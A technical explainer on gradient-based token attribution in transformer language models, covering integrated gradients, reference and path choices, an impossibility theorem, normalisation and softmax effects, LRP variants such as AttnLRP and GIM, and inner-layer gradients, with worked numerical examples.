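Each short step along the path changes S by the sum of every input's gradient times its movement. These changes add up to the difference in S between the endpoints, so the inputs' scores do too. If the log-probability of "Apple" is −0.5 with the real prompt and −9.5 with the reference, the scores of the prompt tokens add up to 9. Adding the scores of the tokens in a sentence, or in one step of a model's written reasoning, therefore gives that segment's share.

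A cue's share of the output differs from the effect of deleting it. Deleting one cue changes f by 0 and deleting both changes it by 1, so a share of 0.5 matches neither. With ten such cues, each would score 0.1, so a low score could mean only that the document repeats itself. Shrikumar and colleagues found the same dilution in their own method when the target is a probability. An input that scores 0.5 alone scores 0.25 when an equally strong input is added, because the first input already brings the probability close to 1. They recommend explaining the value before the final sigmoid or softmax, where each input keeps its full score. This does not help if the saturation happens earlier in the network.

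Completeness also doesn't determine how to divide the total among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. On the straight path from (0, 0), x₁ is always the smaller input, so integrated gradients gives it a score of 1 and gives x₂ a score of 0, even though setting x₂ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. The Shapley–Shubik method switches the inputs on one at a time, averages each input's effect over all orders, and gives each a score of 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

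### The case from axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues chose their method by listing properties that any attribution method should have. If the input and the reference differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature should get a nonzero score. Plain gradients fail this test under saturation. A feature that the function does not depend on should get a score of zero. Two networks that compute the same function should get the same scores, however they are built. If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores should be the same weighted sum of theirs.

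Only methods that integrate gradients along a path from the reference to the input satisfy these requirements and completeness. If inputs that play identical roles must also receive equal scores, the path must be straight. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, points out that this choice still depends on assumptions, because the proofs consider only certain kinds of method and path.

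DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues propose, also violates one of the axioms. It compares the value of every internal unit with its value on a reference input, and propagates the ratios of these differences backwards in a single pass. In the two-cue example it also gives each cue 0.5, with a fraction of the computation. But the chain rule does not hold for ratios of large differences, so DeepLIFT can give the same token different scores in two networks that compute the same function.

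### Choosing a reference for text

The choice of reference determines what the scores measure. If the reference in the two-cue example is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), f is 1 along the whole path and both cues score zero. A token whose vector equals the reference always scores zero, even if the output depends heavily on it.

Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture as the baseline for images and vectors of zeros for text. The zero vectors correspond to no word, and they argue that this works because training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors. Other researchers use the embedding of the padding token, which fills unused positions. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) objects that the padding embedding is untrained and may happen to be close to a meaningful word. For models such as BERT, which learn by filling in masked words, Enguehard recommends the mask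 token and found that it greatly improved integrated gradients on sentiment classifiers.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens at any position, so the mask's embedding comes to represent missing information. Most current language models predict the next token and have no mask token, and neither zeros nor padding represent missing information in these models.

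Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid the problem by using neither a reference nor a gradient. To score a token, they compare the probability of the response given the full prompt with its average probability over every possible replacement for that token, weighted by how well each replacement fits the rest of the prompt. A negative score means that, on average, the replacements would have made the response more likely. The formula sums over the whole vocabulary, so GPT-2 requires about 50,000 alternative prompts for each token scored.

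### Paths between words

Even with a good reference, the intermediate points on the path are blends of two embeddings and usually don't match any word. The model wasn't trained on such vectors, so its gradients there may be a poor guide to how it handles real text. Near a reference of zeros, normalisation inside the model can make this worse, because dividing by the size of a nearly zero vector produces very large gradients.

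In *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, Sanyal and Ren (2021) bend the path so that it passes close to real words. From each point, their method searches the neighbouring words for a suitable next point, then adjusts that word's vector so that every entry keeps moving towards the reference. On a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, this reduced the average distance to the nearest word from 0.344 to 0.229. When they removed the top-scoring 20% of words, the predicted class's probability fell by 0.248 with straight paths and by 0.310 with the new paths, so the new scores identified more influential words.

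Enguehard repeated the comparison with the mask token as the reference, and the straight path did better, by 0.445 to 0.384 on the same type of model and dataset. The reference seems to have mattered more than the path. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) has since proposed another path that stays near real words and reports better results than existing methods on almost all its measures, so the question is still open.

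Enguehard's own method moves one word at a time from the mask to its real embedding and leaves the rest of the sentence intact. It scored 0.473 in the same test. But completeness applies to each word separately, so a word's score, before a shared rescaling, equals the change in output from masking that word alone. One forward pass per word would measure this change directly. The method also gives both cues in the two-cue example a score of zero, which is the failure that integrated gradients was meant to fix.

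### The number of steps

In practice, a computer averages the gradient at m evenly spaced points. Each point needs a forward and a backward pass, so 50 points take about 50 times as much computation as input × gradient. The number of passes does not depend on the length of the text, unlike with token-by-token deletion.

With a reference of zeros and one step, taken at the real input, integrated gradients equals input × gradient and gives both cues zero. With five steps, at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the gradient is 1 at two of the five points, so each cue scores 0.4. The total is 0.8, but completeness requires it to be 1, so the total can be used to check the approximation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network.

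Work on larger models often uses far fewer steps. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) uses 16 steps on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models to save memory, and Nguyen and colleagues use five on models of similar size. Five steps were enough to make the signs of the scores useful. When they removed the tokens with the most negative scores, the models shifted towards the preferred answer, and removing the tokens with the most positive scores had the opposite effect.

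An inaccurate total does not necessarily mean a poor ranking of tokens. For a BERT sentiment classifier, Enguehard found that increasing the number of steps from 50 to 250 reduced the gap in the total from 0.304 to 0.055 but changed the result of the word-removal test only from 0.345 to 0.352.

SmoothGrad, a method from 2017, also averages gradients, but at random points around the real input:

SmoothGrad = (1/n) Σ ∇S(x + εₖ), with the sum over n samples of random noise εₖ

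SmoothGrad averages the gradient over copies of the input with random noise added, to reduce the noise in gradient maps of images. It needs no reference input, and its scores do not add up to a difference in output. When the output is saturated, the scores stay near zero unless the added noise is large enough to reach the region where the gradient is nonzero. In the two-cue example, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each cue almost never reaches that region, so the average gradient stays at practically zero. With a standard deviation of 0.5, about 8% of the samples reach it, where the gradient is 1, so each cue gets a score of about 0.08. For text, adding noise to a token's embedding produces a vector that matches no word.

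### An impossibility theorem

Completeness looks like a guarantee that the scores are informative. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for some common uses it guarantees very little. Their theorem has four premises:

1. The method is complete, so its scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the reference (or the average output over several references).
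2. The method is linear in a limited sense. If the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, then each feature's score depends only on its own function, value and reference.
3. The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the reference lies outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
4. The class of possible models is rich. For any behaviour inside the neighbourhood, it contains models that behave that way there and follow any simple piecewise-linear course outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

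Suppose a rule uses only the attribution scores to decide which of two behaviours a model has near the input, such as whether its output rises or falls with the feature. Let a be the rule's lowest chance of being right over all models whose output rises, and b its lowest chance over all models whose output falls. By the theorem, a + b is at most 1, and a coin toss also achieves a sum of 1.

A model with one feature shows why. Let the input be 1 and the reference 0. By completeness, the feature's score must be f(1) − f(0). If f(x) = x, the score is 1 and the output is rising at the input. If f instead climbs from 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5 and then falls to 1 at x = 1, the score is still 1, but the output is falling at the input. Linearity extends this to models with many features, because one can choose a model that uses only one of them. In a rich class of models, one can freely choose the curve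 far from the input, so any score can occur with any behaviour near the input.

The plain gradient is 1 for one of these functions and −1 for the other, so it distinguishes them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient always detects whether the output responds to a feature, provided the neighbourhood is small enough. It is therefore more reliable than integrated gradients for questions about small changes.

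The proof concerns the worst case, and the methods might work better on real networks. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether a feature's score showed which way to change the feature to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a complete method based on averaging over subsets of features, did little better than chance in almost every case. Gradients and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. None of the experiments used language models.

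The theorem depends on the richness of the model class, as Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge. Most attribution methods correctly recover the behaviour of a linear model. But Bilodeau and colleagues show that even for a simple class of one-variable polynomials, a complete and linear score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time, on average over the models.

A better reply is that the theorem concerns only particular uses of the scores. It rules out using them to infer what happens near the input. Completeness still holds, because it concerns the total difference in output between the input and the reference. Deleting a token is more like jumping to the reference than making a small change, and the third premise places the reference outside the neighbourhood. The theorem therefore does not settle whether integrated gradients can rank tokens by the effect of deleting them. The examples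 with two cues and with min(x₁, x₂) show that the method can fail at this too, because inputs interact.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) addresses interactions between features. It notes that, as expected, one score per feature cannot describe a highly nonlinear model, and proves that such scores also fail for very simple functions when features are correlated. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. In the two-cue example, a group containing both cues would get a score of 1. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. That result is about equally good models that rank the features differently, so it matters less when explaining a single fixed model.

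Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and running the model as many times as the answer requires. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark with a success rate above 90%, if the output cannot change too steeply. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, deleting each token alone takes 1,001 forward passes, and finding every pair that behaves like the two cues would take another 499,500.

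## How normalisation and softmax distort gradients

Every transformer layer normalises its input hidden states, and every attention head applies a softmax to its scores. Gradients through these two operations can shrink or cancel out even at tokens that the prediction depends on. Several attribution methods therefore change the backward pass through these operations.

### Normalisation ignores length

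The root mean square by which RMSNorm divides a vector is proportional to the vector's length. Leaving out constants and the learned rescaling, a logit has the form

f(h) = w · h / ‖h‖

where h is the final hidden state at the last position and w is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. Suppose w = (1, 0) and h = (3, 4). The length of h is 5, so f is 3/5 = 0.6. Doubling h to (6, 8) gives 6/10, which is again 0.6, because f depends only on the direction of h. The gradient is

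∇f = (w − f h/‖h‖) / ‖h‖ = ((1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8)) / 5 = (0.128, −0.096)

Changing the length of h does not change f, so the gradient is perpendicular to h, and input × gradient is 3 × 0.128 − 4 × 0.096 = 0. The same is true of every logit, and therefore of every log-probability and contrast, so input × gradient at the final hidden state is zero whatever the model predicts.

In real models, a tiny fraction of the total score survives LayerNorm because implementations add a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proves that this fraction is 1 − Var/(Var + ε), where Var is the variance of the vector's entries. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, about 0.001% of the score is left.

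Input × gradient is not exactly zero at every layer. Suppose the hidden state before the last layer is (3, 4) and the layer adds (1, 0), giving a final state of (4, 4) and an f of 0.71. Doubling the earlier state gives (6, 8) + (1, 0) = (7, 8), and f falls to 0.66 because the layer's addition is now a smaller part of the sum. The length of the earlier state therefore affects f, and the state's input × gradient is −0.09. But for tokens before the last position, the score is also zero at the input to the last layer, because only normalised copies of their hidden states can still affect the prediction.

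Normalisation also affects the gradient norm. If h is (30, 40) instead of (3, 4), f is still 0.6, but the gradient is (0.0128, −0.0096), a tenth of what it was, because a step of fixed length turns a longer vector by a smaller angle. Gradient norms therefore shrink as hidden states grow, even when those states are no less important to the output.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) report in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that the length of the first token's hidden state jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3 of GPT-2 Medium. All else being equal, this would reduce the gradient norm through the next normalisation by a factor of about seven. Differences in gradient norm between positions or layers therefore partly reflect differences in hidden-state length. In the example with h = (3, 4) and h = (30, 40), multiplying the gradient norm by the length of h removes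 this effect, since the product is 0.8 for both.

### Tokens that hide each other

For token i, let sᵢ be an attention head's score before the softmax, aᵢ the resulting weight and vᵢ the value vector, and let o be the head's output. The weights respond to the scores just as a model's output probabilities respond to its logits. Multiplying these rates by the values and adding them up gives

∂o/∂sᵢ = aᵢvᵢ − aᵢ Σ aₖvₖ = aᵢ(vᵢ − o)

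A small change to a token's score therefore matters only to the extent that the token's value differs from what the head already outputs.

Suppose a prompt states twice that Apple owns Beats Music. A head gives each "Apple" a weight of 0.45 and the word "the" a weight of 0.1. The value is 1 for both mentions of "Apple" and 0 for "the", so the output is 0.9.

| Token | Weight | Value | Derivative of o with respect to the score | Change in o if the head ignores the token |
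|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Apple", first mention | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.045 | −0.08 |
| "Apple", second mention | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.045 | −0.08 |
| "the" | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 × (0 − 0.9) = −0.09 | +0.10 |

The derivative for each "Apple" is half that for "the", yet removing both mentions from the head's attention reduces its output from 0.9 to 0. Removing only one has little effect, because softmax shifts most of the freed weight to the other. This is the same saturation as in the two-cue example.

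The derivative can shrink even without duplicates. If a single "Apple" has a weight of 0.99 and everything else has a value of 0, the derivative is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, although the whole output comes from that token.

The derivative of o with respect to a value vector is its attention weight, 0.45 for each "Apple", so the gradient through the values detects both. The problem arises for information that affects the output through the queries and keys, which determine where the head attends.

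Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this effect attention self-repair and looked for it in language models. Among the most influential 1% of attention weights, they searched for cases where several tokens with substantial weight had nearly the same effect on the output. Every input contained such cases, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. Removing the two largest scores together consistently changed the output by more than the sum of the changes from removing each separately. The counts depend on their thresholds for "substantial" and "nearly the same", but the comparison of joint and separate removals is direct evidence that the effect is real.

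### Holding the distorting factors fixed

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method from 2015, divides up the output instead of differentiating it. It starts with the logit's value, called its relevance, and splits it among the units of each layer in proportion to their contributions in the forward pass. For example, if a unit with a relevance of 5 has a value of 10, the sum of 6 from one input and 4 from another, the inputs receive relevances of 3 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except for the part that bias terms absorb.

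Ali and colleagues showed that input × gradient can be written in the same form, so one can check where the total changes. LayerNorm removes almost all of the total. Attention adds or removes an amount that depends on how the attention scores covary with the vectors they weight.

They fix this by treating both the attention weights and the normalisation factor as constants during the backward pass. In the example with h = (3, 4), the factor 1/‖h‖ is then fixed at 0.2. The gradient becomes 0.2 × (1, 0) = (0.2, 0), and input × gradient is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, which equals f. In the attention example, the two mentions of "Apple" get 0.45 each and "the" gets 0, which adds up to the output of 0.9. In code, the change takes one instruction in each attention head and each LayerNorm, followed by ordinary input × gradient. The backward pass is also faster because it has less to compute.

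Ali and colleagues tested the method on transformer classifiers for seven text datasets. They replaced every token with a placeholder, restored the original tokens in order of their scores, and recorded the probability of the correct class along the way. A higher average means that the method ranked the useful tokens first. These are the results for two sets of film reviews:

| Backward pass | SST-2 | IMDB |
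|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 |
| Ordinary input × gradient | 0.847 | 0.920 |
| Attention weights fixed | 0.855 | 0.911 |
| Normalisation fixed | 0.907 | 0.935 |
| Both fixed | 0.908 | 0.939 |

Fixing both the normalisation and the attention weights did best on all seven text datasets. On the IMDB film reviews, nearly all of the gain came from fixing the normalisation, and fixing only the attention weights made the result slightly worse.

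### Relevance for queries and keys

When the backward pass holds the attention weights fixed, a token gets credit for the information a head copies from it, but not for influencing where the head attends. In "Beats Music is owned by", the words "is owned" may matter mainly because they help the last position pick out the right information from "Music". This backward pass would miss that contribution.

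*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) extends relevance propagation to the path through the attention weights. Wherever the model multiplies two quantities, such as attention weights and values, AttnLRP assigns half of the relevance to each. It then passes the weights' half back through the softmax by input × gradient and splits the result equally between queries and keys.

The softmax step in AttnLRP does not preserve total relevance. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) argue that this is defensible because softmax produces nonzero weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output behaves like a bias term. The paper, which compares decomposition-based methods on subject-verb agreement, also shows how to compute AttnLRP as input × gradient with a modified backward pass, which makes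 it faster and simpler to implement. Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP was more faithful than the alternatives on LLaMA 2, Mixtral 8x7B, Flan-T5 and vision transformers.

Since AttnLRP uses the ordinary softmax derivative, duplicated tokens can still hide each other's influence. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether propagating relevance through the softmax improves attributions. It masks each token in turn in BERT classifiers and correlates the resulting changes in output with the attribution scores. On SST, the correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for the version with fixed attention weights. On the longer IMDB reviews, the two were nearly equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. Integrated gradients reached −0.05 on SST and 0.00 on IMDB.

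When You and colleagues switched methods one layer at a time, fixing the attention weights helped most in the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's rule could be better in the early ones. The ranking also depends on the test. When they removed tokens cumulatively in order of their scores, AttnLRP did slightly better on SST (0.83 versus 0.79). Masking single tokens misses duplicated information, so a high correlation with the masking results doesn't show that a method scores that information correctly.

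Relevance patching (RelP), from 2025, applies LRP's rules to attribution patching. It multiplies the difference between a component's activations on two contrasting prompts by LRP's backward coefficients instead of by the gradient. In the normalisation example, replacing (3, 4) with (4, 3) raises f from 0.6 to 0.8. The gradient gives an estimated rise of 0.128 + 0.096 = 0.224. LRP's coefficients, (0.2, 0), give 0.2, which is exact here because the two vectors have the same length.

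### Gradient Interaction Modifications

Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), a method by Edin and colleagues, makes three changes to the backward pass. The first, a temperature-adjusted softmax gradient, addresses the problem of duplicated tokens. The forward pass is unchanged, but the backward pass recomputes the softmax after dividing all scores by a temperature of 2, which makes the weights more equal. In the example, the weights change from (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) to about (0.40, 0.40, 0.19). Leaving aside a constant factor, the derivative for each "Apple" rises from 0.045 to 0.077.

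The effect is larger when the duplicates hold more of the weight. With weights of (0.495, 0.495, 0.01), the derivative rises from 0.005 to 0.031. "The" still has twice the derivative of each "Apple" in both cases, because the derivatives for all scores in a head must sum to zero. The adjustment strengthens the signal that reaches queries and keys but does not correct the ranking of these three tokens.

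GIM also holds the normalisation factor fixed, as Ali and colleagues do, but Edin and colleagues give an additional reason. Removing one component from the residual stream usually shortens the vector, so normalisation amplifies the remaining components and partly compensates for the loss. True gradients include this compensation, so they make the component look less important.

The remaining change, gradient normalisation, halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. Suppose X = 3, the query is 4X = 12 and the key is 5X = 15, so their product is 180. Setting X to zero removes all 180, but input × gradient gives

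3 × (4 × 15 + 5 × 12) = 360

The gradient includes the effect of X twice, once through the query and once through the key. Halving it gives the correct value, 180. GIM halves the gradient for the products of queries and keys, of attention weights and values, and of the two intermediate vectors that a gated MLP multiplies together.

Edin and colleagues first tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which measures whether a method finds the model components responsible for a behaviour. GIM averaged 2.13 across tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions on four models of up to 8 billion parameters, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier method with a full set of results and 0.93 for ordinary gradients. On a second measure, which ignores the signs of the scores, GIM did about the same as a method based on integrated gradients. Much of GIM's advantage may therefore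 come from distinguishing components that support a behaviour from those that work against it.

For token attribution they used seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and six text classification and question-answering datasets. One of their measures, comprehensiveness, is higher when removing the top-scoring tokens changes the output more. These are the results for LLaMA-3.2 3B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions:

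| Method | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 0.45 |
| Input × gradient, normalisation fixed | 0.45 |
| Input × gradient, gradients halved at products | 0.48 |
| Input × gradient, both changes | 0.72 |
| GIM (both changes and adjusted softmax) | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.52 |
| AttnLRP | 0.70 |

The two changes are very effective together here but nearly useless separately. The adjusted softmax added nothing, and its effect elsewhere was mixed. It raised the score for Qwen-2.5 3B from 0.50 to 0.63 on HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, but lowered the score for Qwen-2.5 1.5B from 0.62 to 0.51 on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. Edin and colleagues chose the temperature using FEVER and HateXplain with one of the models, so these datasets are not entirely independent tests.

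GIM did best in most combinations of model and dataset, but its lead over AttnLRP was often small, and AttnLRP sometimes did better. Both usually did much better than ordinary input × gradient.

### Scores that are no longer derivatives

A true gradient correctly predicts the effect of a sufficiently small change, but the modified backward passes do not guarantee this. With normalisation held fixed, the coefficients at h = (3, 4) are (0.2, 0), which predict that making h 1% longer would raise f by 0.006. The true gradient correctly predicts no change.

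Baroni and colleagues measured the error caused by holding the normalisation factor fixed. Direct logit attribution estimates how much an attention head adds to a logit without passing through later components. It multiplies the head's output by the unembedding matrix and keeps the normalisation factor from the original run. Subtracting the head's output from the final hidden state and normalising again gives the exact effect. On 1,000 text sequences in GPT-2 Small, the average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect. Fixing the factor can therefore improve a ranking of tokens and still give poor estimates of the size of an effect.

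AttnLRP's scores also depend on the order in which a program carries out a calculation. You et al. give the example of the function x₁x₂x₃ with the values 2, 3 and 4, which equals 24. AttnLRP splits the relevance in half at each product, so the scores are 6, 6 and 12 if the program first multiplies x₁ by x₂, but 12, 6 and 6 if it first multiplies x₂ by x₃. This violates the axiom of Sundararajan et al. that networks computing the same function should get the same scores. Input × gradient gives each input 24 in both cases, which is also how much the output falls when that input is set to zero.

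You et al. built two small attention networks without softmax that computed the same function but multiplied their matrices in a different order. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79, whereas the scores from integrated gradients agreed perfectly. GIM halves gradients at the same kinds of products as AttnLRP, so in principle its scores can also differ between networks that compute the same function.

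Averaging modified gradients along a path does not restore completeness either, because they are generally not the derivatives of any function. Relevance propagation can also lose part of the total in places its rules do not cover. *Revisiting LRP* criticises existing transformer versions for ignoring positional encoding, the information about each token's position in the text.

Edin and colleagues acknowledge that GIM's rules are approximations. The adjusted softmax assumes that all interacting attention scores change together, which is appropriate only if the removal would affect them all. Halving assumes that a component contributes fully to both factors of a product. If an attention head affects the queries in a later layer but not the keys, the ordinary gradient counts its effect once, so halving it gives half the correct value.

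### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

If normalisation were the main cause of error in gradient estimates, removing it should improve them. Baroni and colleagues removed it from all four sizes of GPT-2 (124 million to 1.5 billion parameters) by replacing the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a constant, which leaves a linear operation. They replaced one LayerNorm at a time and trained the model briefly after each replacement so that it could adapt. For the largest model, prediction loss on a filtered text collection rose by only about 0.03. The error of direct logit attribution fell to zero, as expected.

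Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate. Baroni and colleagues used 480 prompts that GPT-2 Small should complete with the correct one of two names. Before each layer, they replaced hidden states with those from a contrasting prompt and compared the measured effects with the gradient estimates. As a control, they used a version of the model with the same additional training but with LayerNorm intact. Averaged over the layers, accuracy was 0.026 lower without LayerNorm, a small drop compared with the standard deviation of 0.082 between layers. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the errors probably come from other nonlinear parts of the transformer, which include the attention softmax and the MLPs.

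This result is compatible with the gains that Ali and colleagues found from fixing normalisation, because the two experiments concern different changes. Input × gradient estimates the effect of moving a vector to zero, and the gradient through normalisation vanishes in that direction. Attribution patching moves from one real hidden state to another, which usually changes the vector's direction as well. For example, in the step from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the true gradient's estimate was off by only 0.024, so removing the normalisation could not have improved it by much.

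## What a gradient at an inner layer measures

A backward pass also gives a gradient for every hidden state. Inner-layer gradients measure something different from a gradient at the embeddings, so they are not simply token scores for each layer. Researchers also use the name "layer-wise gradient" for two other derivatives.

### Three derivatives with one name

| Derivative | Question it answers |
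|---|---|
| Hidden state with respect to an input token, ∂h(j, ℓ)/∂h(i, 0) | Which input tokens does this hidden state depend on? |
| Target with respect to a hidden state, ∂S/∂h(i, ℓ) | How would the output respond if this hidden state changed? |
| Training loss with respect to a layer's weights, ∂Loss/∂W(ℓ) | How would training change this layer? |

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses the Jacobian of a hidden state with respect to the input tokens to study how BERT mixes information from different tokens. For each hidden state, the paper divides the size of each input token's Jacobian by the total over all input tokens, so the shares add up to 1. These shares describe how the model built the hidden state, and they would be the same even if no later layer used it.

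The layer gradient is the derivative of the target with respect to a hidden state. At layer 0 it is the ordinary gradient at the embeddings, which Liu and colleagues use in Jacobian Scopes. At higher layers it gives each position a score, but the vector at that position has already been through part of the model.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights describes how training would change the weights. Li, Li and Zhou (2024), in *What Happened in LLM Layers when Trained for Fast vs. Slow Thinking*, computed such gradients for ten models, using training answers with and without written reasoning. In Qwen2-1.5B, on one set of maths questions, the gradient size for the value weights differed between neighbouring layers by 17.32 on average for answers without reasoning and by 0.64 for answers with detailed reasoning. A layer applies the same weights at every position, so the gradient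 for those weights adds up the effects from all positions and doesn't show which token mattered.

The chain rule connects the other two derivatives:

∂S/∂h(i, 0) = Σ ∂S/∂h(j, ℓ) · ∂h(j, ℓ)/∂h(i, 0), with the sum over all positions j

Tracing the output back to the input text requires both the layer gradient and the Jacobian. The layer gradient measures how strongly the output responds to the hidden state at position j, and the Jacobian measures how strongly that state depends on input token i.

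### Positions and words

Brunner and colleagues measured how much a position's own token contributes to its hidden state at different layers. They ran 408 text samples through BERT, which has 12 layers. The median contribution was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. In the last two layers, a different token contributed the most at 30% of positions. Most of the context came from nearby tokens, though distant tokens contributed more in deeper layers.

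Brunner and colleagues could usually still recover the original word from the last layer's hidden state. They trained a linear transformation to do this, and in 93% of cases the transformed hidden state was closer to the embedding of its own token than to that of any other token in the same text. A hidden state can therefore identify its word while responding mostly to changes in other words.

BERT's attention runs in both directions, but a model that predicts the next token also mixes information from different tokens, at every position after the first. In the "Beats Music" prompt, a large layer gradient at "Music" after layer 20 would mean that the output is sensitive to the vector there, but we could not tell from it whether "Beats" or "Music" had supplied the relevant information. Brunner and colleagues criticise methods that add up the attention to one position over several layers, because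 the position may hold a different mixture at each layer.

### After the last layer

After the last layer, the model computes its prediction from the hidden state at the last position alone. *IG-Lens* (2026) points out that this step contains no attention and no MLP. Changing the final hidden state at "Music" therefore cannot affect the prediction after "by".

For a single predicted token, the gradient after the last layer is exactly zero at every earlier position. This holds for every prompt and for any target computed from that prediction, whether a logit, a log-probability or a contrast. "Beats" may have determined the answer, but after the last layer its whole effect is in the vector at "by". One layer lower, the gradient at "Music" can still be nonzero, because the last layer's attention can bring information from "Music" to "by".

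### A three-token example

Suppose a model has three tokens and two layers, and each hidden state is a single number. If x is the column of these three numbers, each layer adds A·x to x, where A is a matrix of fixed attention weights. A layer therefore multiplies x by I + A, where I is the identity matrix. There is no normalisation and no MLP. For the first layer, I + A₁ is

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
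|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Position 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Position 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The zeros are there because no position can attend to later ones. The target is the number at position 3 after layer 2, and the last row of I + A₂ is (0.1, 0.7, 1.2).

After layer 2 the gradient is (0, 0, 1), since the target is the third number itself. After layer 1 it is the last row of I + A₂. To get the gradient at the embeddings, we multiply each entry of that row by the matching row of I + A₁ and add the results:

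0.1 × (2, 0, 0) + 0.7 × (0.6, 1.4, 0) + 1.2 × (0.1, 0.6, 1.3) = (0.74, 1.70, 1.56)

| Where we take the gradient | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Share of position 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.74 | 1.70 | 1.56 | 18.5% |
| After layer 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 5% |
| After layer 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The first token's share falls from 18.5% to 5% to 0 because each gradient describes a different change. The model, the input and the output are the same in every row. If all three embeddings are 1, the target is 4, and setting the first embedding to 0 lowers it by 0.74. Leaving the embeddings alone and setting position 1 to 0 after layer 1 lowers the target by only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, because positions 2 and 3 have already taken in 0.6 and 0.1 from the first token and keep those amounts.

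Meanwhile, the last position's share rises from 39% to 60% to 100%. It must reach 100% in any model that makes a single prediction from that position, so the rise alone is not evidence that the model has stopped using the earlier text.

### Answers with several tokens

If the answer is "Tim Cook", the model predicts "Tim" from the last prompt position and "Cook" from the position of "Tim". When the target is the log-probability of the whole answer, the gradient after the last layer can be nonzero at both positions. It is zero at all earlier prompt positions and at "Cook", whose hidden state is used only to predict what follows the answer.

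After the last layer, each of these gradients concerns only the prediction made at its own position. At lower layers, the effects on different predictions add up. In the three-token example, let token 3 be the first token of a two-token answer. The target is then the sum of the numbers at positions 2 and 3. If the second row of I + A₂ is (0.5, 1.5, 0), the gradients are

- (2.64, 3.80, 1.56) at the embeddings
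- (0.6, 2.2, 1.2) after layer 1
- (0, 1, 1) after layer 2

The first token's share at the embeddings rises from 18.5% to 33% because that token affects both predictions. Token 3 can affect only the second prediction, and its share falls from 39% to 19.5%.

*Hierarchical Token Prepending* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares similar cases for text embeddings, where a single vector represents a whole document. It gives an upper bound on that vector's sensitivity to token i, using a matrix that describes the mixing between positions. The bound contains one entry of the matrix if the vector comes from the last position, and the average of a column if the vector is the average over all positions. A target with several answer tokens lies between these cases because it depends on some of the positions.

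### Adding up the paths

The first token's gradient in the single-prediction example is a sum of three products:

0.74 = 0.1 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.6 + 1.2 × 0.1

Each product corresponds to one path from token 1 to the output. The information can stay at position 1 in the first layer and move to position 3 in the second, move to position 2 in the first layer and position 3 in the second, or move to position 3 in the first layer and stay there.

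The same holds for a model with L layers. Let J(k ← j) be the Jacobian of one layer's output at position k with respect to its input at position j. Then

∂h(n, L)/∂h(i, 0) = Σ J(n ← k_{L−1}) ··· J(k₂ ← k₁) J(k₁ ← i)

where the sum covers every sequence of positions with i ≤ k₁ ≤ … ≤ k_{L−1} ≤ n. This formula is exact if each J includes everything in its layer. For the gradient after layer ℓ, the paths start at that layer and have L − ℓ steps. After the last layer no steps remain, so only position n can have a nonzero gradient.

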